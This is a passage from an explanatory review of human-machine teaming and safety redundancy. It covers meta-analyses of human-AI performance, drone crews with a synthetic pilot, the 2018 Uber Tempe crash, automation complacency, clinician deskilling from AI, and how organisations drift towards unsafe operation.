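|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. An effect of −0.23 would move an average score down to about the 41st percentile. The checking formula may explain why the result depended on whether the person or the AI was more accurate. When the AI was more accurate, people had few mistakes to correct and many right answers that they could change to wrong ones. People were probably also better at judging when to accept the AI's advice if they were more accurate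 than the AI.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* calls this pattern a "performance paradox", in which teams do worse than AI alone at decisions but gain in creative work. Both claims are slightly too strong. The meta-analysis compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and sometimes that was the person. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creative tasks, and their average was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although it was significantly better than the average for decisions.

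According to the same review, explanations of an AI's reasoning should help people and machines adapt to each other and form a shared understanding of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving people explanations or showing them the AI's confidence. This doesn't rule out a benefit from the arrangement in the flagging example, because there the machine's confidence determines which cases the person checks, while a displayed score leaves the person to work out how to use it.

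The meta-analysis is strong evidence about tasks that either party could complete alone, such as classifying an image or judging whether a review is fake. It provides much less evidence about a robot and an operator who have to connect a hose together. Most of the experiments also paired people with AI only briefly, so participants had little time to learn when to rely on the AI. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their own field, where researchers concentrate on assigning roles and coordinating work, and much less on how teams improve in the long run.

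### Studies with newer systems

Most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis predate today's language models. Later studies show that a more capable machine does not guarantee a better human-machine team. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

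When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right type of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and did not always pick out the correct suggestion from the models' replies, so accuracy fell before there was a final answer to check. The models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the person told it.

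An experiment on new product ideas gave a more favourable result. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The scores below show the average quality of their proposals, in standard deviations above that of individuals without AI.

| Arrangement | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
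| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

AI helped individuals at least as much as a human colleague did, and adding a colleague when someone already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02. This is consistent with the earlier finding that AI helps people with creative work. But the experiment did not include proposals from AI alone, so it cannot show how much the people contributed or whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone.

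Speed is harder to assess because people misjudge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that programmers from the original group were now about 18% faster with AI, but the data were also consistent with a slight slowdown. Many had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller. The change suggests that better tools and more practice can turn a slowdown into a speedup, but both studies compared people using AI only with people working without it.

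The nursing experiment in the resilience account shows that the result can also vary within one job, depending on how accurate the AI's predictions are. To find out whether nurses and AI do better together, a hospital would therefore need to know how often the predictions are misleading and how nurses respond to them.

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues studied crews flying a simulated drone to photograph targets, a task in which no crew member could succeed alone. A navigator planned the route and passed on the restrictions at each target, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer adjusted the camera and reported when the picture was good enough. The pilot and photographer had to negotiate because the right altitude depended on the camera settings.

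In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues compared 30 drone crews, each with a pilot and two human teammates. In ten crews, the pilot was a computer program built on a model of human thinking, which exchanged text messages with the teammates. In another ten, the pilot was an ordinary participant. In the last ten, the pilot was an experienced member of the research team, who also prompted the teammates for information at the right moments. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions.

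The crews with the experienced pilot performed best. Those with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as those with an ordinary human pilot, but processed each target less efficiently. The synthetic pilot communicated adequately when it needed something but rarely anticipated what the others would need. This matters because, according to the National Academies, the most successful military teams communicated clearly to help each other and took on extra tasks when necessary.

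In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) then examined how the crews coordinated. They recorded who sent messages and when, and measured how often each crew returned to the same pattern. Crews with the synthetic pilot were rigid, repeating much the same pattern whatever happened. Crews with an ordinary human pilot were less stable. Crews with the experienced pilot fell in between, regular enough to work smoothly but flexible enough to adapt when the task changed.

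Pilots also affected how their crewmates communicated. The two people working with a passive synthetic pilot gradually became more passive too. This is some of the best available evidence for the National Academies' statement, because replacing one member changed how the others behaved, and assessing the navigator alone would have missed that. It also fits the Blocks World experiments in the design account, in which a machine's independence could leave its human partner worse informed.

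The finding on rigidity is awkward for Lawless, who expects a team to improve as its members lose independent ways to vary and come to act as a unit. The crews with the synthetic pilot varied least but did not perform best. Lawless could reply that their rigidity came from a passive program rather than real interdependence, but he would then need a way to tell the two apart before seeing the results.

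In a later experiment, 22 pairs of people worked with a pilot they believed was synthetic but who was actually a trained researcher. The researchers staged three kinds of failure. In an automation failure, a crew member's display stopped showing information the crew needed. In an autonomy failure, the pilot behaved strangely, such as by moving on before the photographer had taken the picture. In a simulated cyber-attack, the pilot gave false information while flying the drone towards enemy territory. Crews with moderately flexible coordination coped better with all three.

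These experiments support the resilience account's claim that a team needs room to change how it works, but they do not show that flexibility alone caused the better results. The experienced pilot in the first study also knew the task better than the other pilots, and skilled crews in the later study may have been both more flexible and better at handling failures. The synthetic pilot was also much less capable of conversation than a current language model. A stronger test would randomly assign crews to rigid or flexible procedures, with the same pilot, and then stage the failures.

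### Rare and severe failures

In a measure of average performance, a small mistake counts as much as a fatal one unless the researchers weight them differently. Suppose a machine working alone makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, ten of them severe. With a person checking, the total rises to 600, but only two are severe. The machine alone is more accurate, at 95% against 94%. But if each severe mistake does as much harm as 100 minor ones, the machine alone does as much harm as 1,490 minor mistakes, and the pair does as much as 798.

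A person working with a machine might correct hundreds of its harmless mistakes but miss the severe ones, which may be rare and unfamiliar. The pair would then be more accurate on average than the machine alone, but no safer. An accuracy score doesn't show how serious mistakes are, so researchers need to report which mistakes the person corrected, which they introduced, and how serious each one was.

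Most experiments are too small to detect rare failures. If a severe failure occurs once in 10,000 decisions, an experiment with 500 decisions has about a 5% chance of including one. At that rate, a service that makes a million decisions a day would have about 100 severe failures daily.

According to Lawless, the car in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 detected an object in the road five seconds before its operator did, but did not warn the operator. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 90 metres in that time. Thousands of uneventful miles would have revealed little about the missing warning, because the operator did not need one on most of them.

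Staging failures, as the drone researchers did, lets experimenters study such moments without waiting for an accident. It shows how well a crew copes once a failure has begun, but not how often failures will occur in ordinary use. To estimate the total harm, researchers have to combine the staged results with records from real operations, which are often held by the companies that run the machines.

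## Whether backups protect the system or weaken it

Safety engineers have long prepared for rare, severe failures by adding redundancy, or backups that can do a part's job if it fails. Lawless, however, holds that redundancy impairs the performance of an interdependent team. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that even safeguards added purely for protection can increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

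### Surplus staff, duplicate functions and independent checks

Part of the dispute comes from the word "redundancy", which Lawless mostly uses to mean surplus staff. His evidence from oil companies and armies compares headcounts, and in his study of Middle Eastern countries he equates redundancy with the number of free riders, who share a group's rewards without contributing. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), he writes that a team must have the fewest members necessary to accomplish its mission. He makes an exception for groups whose members all do the same work, such as people digging a ditch.

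Engineers often use "redundancy" to mean a duplicate function. A car's second brake circuit adds nothing on an ordinary day, but it stops the car if the first circuit leaks. Redundancy can also mean an independent check, as when one pilot confirms the settings another has entered.

Whether a duplicate or a checker is superfluous depends on the mission. One operator may be enough to take a test car around a route, but the fewest necessary may be two if the mission also requires that nobody be killed when the software or the operator fails. Lawless's rule therefore doesn't exclude backups, and the same paper lists the loss of redundant safety systems among the lessons of a fatal crash. The rule and that lesson are compatible only if a safety system that is idle on most days still counts as necessary.

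### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a machine and a person each miss one hazard in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss one hazard in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Suppose a camera and a driver each fail once in 100 times, and 10% of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as glare that blinds both. The shared cause makes both fail once in 1,000 times. Their remaining failures, at a rate of 0.009 each, coincide with a probability of about 0.00008. The total probability that both fail is about 0.00108, or once in 925 times, which is about 11 times higher than if all their failures were independent.

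The person may also rely on the machine and pay less attention. If she misses 20% of hazards as a result, she and the machine both miss one in 500.

| Arrangement | How often every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Attentive person alone | 1 in 100 |
| Person and machine, independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Person and machine, 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three safeguards, 10% of failures shared by all | 1 in 999 |
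| Person who misses 20%, with the same machine | 1 in 500 |
| Person who misses 20%, with a machine that fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 50 |

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps, improving the figure only from 925 to 999. Halving the shared failures of the original two, from 10% to 5%, would improve it to about 1,700. Engineers can therefore gain more by making two backups less likely to fail together than by adding a third.

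An inattentive person with a good machine still does five times better than an attentive person alone, so the backup makes the system safer even though most of its value is lost. With a poor machine, the inattentive person does worse than an attentive person alone. A company that tests unfinished software under a bored supervisor could be in that position.

Backups can also act when they shouldn't, so engineers have to decide whether missing a hazard or acting needlessly is worse. Suppose a car has two braking systems, each of which misses one hazard in 100 and brakes needlessly on one trip in 1,000. If either can brake alone, the car brakes needlessly on about one trip in 500. If both must agree, needless braking becomes very rare, but the car fails to brake for about one hazard in 50.

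### How added safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) illustrates Sagan's reasons with cases from engineering and everyday life.

A single cause can disable every backup. The DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but in one accident, damage to a single part of the fuselage cut all of them. Guards can share a weakness too. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, a site with 50 guards has nearly a 5% chance of employing at least one who would, and each new guard raises that chance.

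Sagan also expected people to shirk when they know others are checking. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

Shirking alone is an unlikely explanation, however. If 100 careless reviewers worked independently, and each had only a 5% chance of noticing the mistake with the switches, the chance that all of them would miss it would be less than 1%. They more likely missed it for a common reason, such as relying on the same drawings or tests.

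Finally, people may take greater risks because they feel protected, which Sagan calls overcompensation. Norman mentions drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. The added risk cancels the benefit only if it is as large as the risk the protection removes.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common causes made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common causes, while overcompensation did not make it backfire. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't show how real guards behave, but they agree with the calculation for Genesis that common causes are the main danger.

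In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) accepts that guards differ from technical components because they affect each other's performance. He adds that the same issues arise in almost any system where managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

Norman also points out that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door. The captain of the USS John S. McCain similarly chose a steering mode that he found more direct but that allowed one station to take control alone. Backups also make a system more complex, which is a reason for caution under Perrow's normal accident theory. A designer therefore cannot estimate the benefit of backups by counting them, although none of these arguments shows that backups usually do harm.

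### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system it was still developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras.

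The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile route that Uber's test cars had travelled about 50,000 times. It had a laser scanner, eight radars and 11 cameras, and the system reported no faults in them. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
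| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

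The software never classified the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object. It was also not programmed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators routinely met such people and trained for them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

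The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay for any hazard that required unusually hard braking, to give the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber's engineers worried about needless extreme manoeuvres. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, though that count does not show how many followed sudden braking.

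After the delay, the car could not avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber allowed the software to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph, because the limits also restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Uber later quadrupled that rate. With the new rate and no delay, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph, with about a third of the energy of the actual impact.

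### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations, slowing the car gave her enough time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian feature. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with the same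 model of car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, who sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to record unusual events. In the autumn of 2017, Uber installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

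The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

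Uber could have discovered this habit, because a camera recorded the operator on every trip. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the 11 months up to February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017. Uber's testing group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

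The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The car and the operator were supposed to back each other up, but each made the other a weaker safeguard. Uber's engineers could justify the braking delay only if the operator was watching, but the car usually drove well enough that she could look away without immediate consequences. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This resembles the shirking and overcompensation that Sagan describes among groups of guards, but it arose with only one person and one machine.

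### What each account would change

Lawless concludes that the car and its operator never became a team. He wants the car to alert the operator to what it senses, detect when she stops paying attention, and stop safely if necessary. An alert about Herzberg would have been hard to give in time. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path, and from 44 mph the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop even with full braking. A warning about every uncertain object might have come earlier, but it would have sounded so often that operators would have learned to ignore it. A warning about the operator's inattention could have come many minutes before the crash.

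Lawless criticizes the car and operator for being independent, whereas reliability engineers want backups to be independent. The two views are compatible because a good backup shares information with its partner but not causes of failure. At Tempe, the car and operator exchanged almost no useful information, yet their failures were linked because the operator's attention depended on how well the car seemed to drive.

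In the design account, the main problem was a lack of observability in both directions. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not that the software kept changing its classification or was holding back the brakes. The software relied on the operator but could not detect whether she was looking. Displaying the software's uncertainty on the tablet would not have alerted an operator who was watching her phone, and might have distracted an attentive one. After the crash, Uber fitted a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

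An analyst using the control account would first ask who could brake. If both automated systems had stayed on, they could have sent the brakes conflicting commands, an overlap in authority. Uber removed the overlap by disabling Volvo's system, but in emergencies its own software held off braking for one second, during which only the operator could brake hard. Managers also had a gap in their control over operators, because they relied on a phone policy and received little feedback about whether operators followed it. The remedy is to make the car brake whatever the operator is doing, set a clear order of priority for conflicting commands, and check that the policy works.

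Resilience researchers would point to the lost safety margin. Uber had given up a second braking system, a second person watching and one second of braking time, and it tested at up to 45 mph. Restoring that margin can help with failures nobody has foreseen. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph. With full braking, a car stops in about 7 metres at that speed, compared with about 21 metres at 44 mph.

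These readings lead to different priorities. Better warnings and displays work only if the operator responds, while automatic braking and lower speeds protect pedestrians even if she does not. An organisation that can afford only one change should therefore not choose a better display, because the operator may not be looking at it. The attention monitor is more useful, but it helps only if someone reacts to the chime or the car stops by itself.

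The accounts also differ on staffing. Uber combined two jobs once the tablet had made a separate recorder unnecessary, which looks like an application of Lawless's rule about superfluous members. But the recorder, who sat in the passenger seat, could also spot hazards and remind the driver to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that removing her increased the demands on the remaining operator and took away a layer of safety. Applying Lawless's rule therefore requires knowing everything a member does for the team, including work outside the job description.

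One crash cannot show how often a second operator prevents harm. A second operator in that car might have been looking at a laptop, or the two operators might have been bored and distracted each other. When Uber brought back the second operator, it reduced the first risk by making that person explicitly responsible for monitoring the road and the system as well as recording events.

The evidence for the Volvo brakes is stronger because researchers could test them. Suppose an operator is looking down 34% of the time, as on this trip, and the brakes fail to prevent 15% of collisions, as in Volvo's simulation. If these failures are independent, both happen together about 5% of the time, compared with 34% for the operator alone. Even if the sensors performed worse than the simulation assumed, the brakes would have been a worthwhile backup.

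Uber had a real reason for disabling the Volvo's built-in safety systems, which supports Sagan's point that safeguards can interfere with each other. But by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash, engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and decided which system had priority over the brakes. The interference justified redesigning the combination or delaying testing, but not running the car on public roads without an equivalent safeguard.

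### Human backups in 2025 and 2026

Machines in more recent cases are more capable, but their human backups have similar weaknesses. In the 2025 experiment with nursing students and nurses, participants were far worse at telling emergencies from other cases when they saw misleading AI predictions than when they had no AI. This pattern is more damaging than general inattention because people failed in the cases where the machine had already failed.

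Averages can hide how often a person and a machine fail together. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in 100 cases, and a person working with it overlooks 5% of problems overall but half of the machine's mistakes. Multiplying the two averages suggests that both will fail together once in 2,000 cases, but the actual rate would be once in 200. An employer therefore needs to measure how the person performs when the machine is wrong.

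The school bus incident in Austin in January 2026 shows that a backup can undo a safe action. The Waymo car had already stopped when the remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A backup that can only stop a car carries less risk of this kind than one that can also tell it to proceed. Waymo could require the software and the remote agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. More cars would then wait unnecessarily, which can also be dangerous, as the stalled cars in San Francisco showed.

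The San Francisco power cut was a common-cause failure, because it confused many cars and overloaded their human backups at the same time.

Shirking may explain why human review became less common as automated review spread at the software company in the resilience account. Reviewers may have done less because they knew that a machine was also checking, or they may have had too much to read. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by randomly giving reviewers similar changes with and without an automated review, while keeping their workload the same. If reviewers found fewer mistakes in the changes that already had an automated review, the automated check would be weakening the human one.

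## How people, machines and safety margins change over time

A backup can grow stronger or weaker even when nobody alters its design. A person who checks a machine every day may get out of practice at the work herself, or may learn which of its answers to doubt. Lawless expects a team to become fitter as its members settle into their roles, at least until it has to replace one of them. Resilience researchers worry that a system can use up its spare capacity during years of smooth running without anyone noticing.

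### Loss of skill and vigilance

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to people who supervise automatic equipment in industrial plants. The equipment runs the plant in normal conditions, and the operator has to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge found it ironic that designers who think operators are unreliable still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate.

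Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching screens may control the plant like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her last action. She also needs more skill than usual, because the plant is probably behaving abnormally if someone has to take over.

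The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

Watching for trouble is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator in the Tempe crash had a similar job.

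Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of masking a growing problem, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 later did. These measures are most expensive for the most reliable systems, where they seem least necessary, because operators of those systems get the least practice at work. Her paper reviews other people's studies and does not test the remedies.

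### Routine gains and losses after a failure

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to find out whether more automation helps while it works and harms when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt many predictions based on levels of automation, but they consider the criteria Onnasch and colleagues used to select studies reasonable. The table gives average rank correlations, which would be 1 if a measure always rose with the degree of automation and −1 if it always fell. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

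| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was sharper when the automation went beyond collecting and analysing information and began to select actions. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure, though, seems to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. This finding is a reason to keep people involved in choosing actions where a failure would be serious, but it is too little evidence for a general rule.

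Rank correlations show how consistently a measure rises or falls but not by how much, which a designer needs to know. Suppose automation prevents ten mistakes a day but causes 100 extra ones in its one breakdown a year. It is well worth having unless one of those 100 mistakes could be a disaster.

The participants in most of the experiments were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose. The results therefore fit a loss of awareness during the task better than the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider emergent. They would rather derive design principles from what researchers observe.

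### The colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among practising doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

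The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the system in place.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
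| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients they examined without AI. At their earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184. The fall of six percentage points in the detection rate was statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change.

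The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

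The last row of the table is another reason for caution. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. It was 3.1 points lower, although this difference could be due to chance. A busier schedule or a change in patients could have reduced detection both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the doctors' skills would not have changed for unrelated reasons. A change in attention is more plausible, since a doctor who is used to the AI's markings may search less carefully on days when none appear. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopy.

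A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six found these polyps more often after AI than before, and three less often.

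Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so doctors may search less carefully only while they regularly have AI. The studies also used different measures, and their margins of error overlap. A hospital whose AI fails for a day is more like the Polish centres.

Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish one. Replying to letters about that study, Budzyń and two co-authors describe it as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

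In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when AI takes over part of the search, doctors may usefully redirect their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. These records would show a hospital whether its own doctors are losing those skills, even if the Polish result turns out to have another cause.

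### When a better machine makes a worse pair

Machines also change while people are using them. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in which people decided whether to accept a machine's recommendations and used the results to learn when it was likely to be wrong. The researchers then replaced the machine with a more accurate one. If the new machine made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one, the person and machine together could do worse than before.

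Suppose an inspector and a machine check 600 metal parts and 400 plastic ones. The inspector alone is right 80% of the time. The old machine is right on 98% of the metal parts and 60% of the plastic ones, so she has learned to accept its results on metal and judge the plastic herself. Together they get 588 metal parts and 320 plastic ones right, or 908 of the 1,000.

An ambitious update is right on 90% of the metal parts and 95% of the plastic ones. A cautious update stays at 98% on metal and improves to 75% on plastic.

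| Parts judged correctly out of 1,000 | Machine alone | Inspector keeps her old habits | Inspector has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 828 | 908 | 908 |
| Ambitious update | 920 | 860 | 920 |
| Cautious update | 888 | 908 | 908 |

The ambitious update makes the machine much more accurate, but the pair gets 48 more parts wrong until the inspector changes her habits. That may take a long time, because she accepts the machine's verdicts on metal parts without checking them. Mistakes on those parts have risen from 12 to 60, and she will notice only if somebody later finds the faulty parts. The cautious update does no harm, but it doesn't help the pair either, because the inspector is still better than the machine at judging plastic.

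Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old machine's correct cases that the new machine also gets right. In the example, the ambitious update gets at most 780 of the old machine's 828 correct cases right, so its compatibility is at most about 94%. They also proposed training the new machine with a heavier penalty for new mistakes, which gives developers some control over the balance between compatibility and accuracy.

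Today's AI systems can change in more ways than the machines in those experiments. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an update can alter both what a model can do and how it fails. A developer may also rewrite the model's standing instructions or safety policies, or connect it to new tools. The model's memory of earlier conversations may change which information it uses. Users may not know about these changes and often cannot prevent them.

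Lou and colleagues do not measure how often such changes harm joint work, and long-term studies of users can easily miss the problem. For instance, the Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran from 2021 to 2025 but used a single version of its detection software. That was sensible for a study of doctors' skills, but the trial cannot show how doctors respond to an update.

Before its staff use a new version of the machine, an organisation can test it on past cases. It should look especially for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, since an overall accuracy score will not reveal them. It can then tell staff where to be careful, and check more of the machine's work in those areas until staff have adjusted.

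### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

Organisations can also become less safe without anyone deciding to take a large risk. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as working inside three boundaries, beyond which it loses too much money, gives its staff more work than they can manage, or has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid losing too much money, and staff find easier ways to work to keep their workload manageable. Both changes tend to push the organisation towards accidents.

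Managers see the accounts every month and staff feel their workload every day, but the boundary of safe operation is much harder to see. So when a company removes a check and nothing bad happens, its managers conclude that the check was unnecessary. The reduced margin becomes normal, and the next cut reduces it further.

The loop can continue for years because accidents are rare. Suppose cuts double a company's annual chance of a serious accident each year, from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8%. The company still has about an 86% chance of getting through all four years without one, so its managers will probably see no accidents while the risk rises eightfold.

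A reliable machine strengthens the loop because long periods pass without incident. Uber's removal of the second operator from its test cars fits this pattern. A safety margin can also shrink without anyone cutting it, as happened when Waymo's fleet outgrew a confirmation procedure from its early deployment.

Bainbridge described a slower drift, in what operators know how to do. The people who monitored automated plants in the early 1980s had often controlled them by hand, and the plants benefited from skills that later operators would not have. A plant's safety record from those years would therefore be a poor guide to its safety after those first operators retired.

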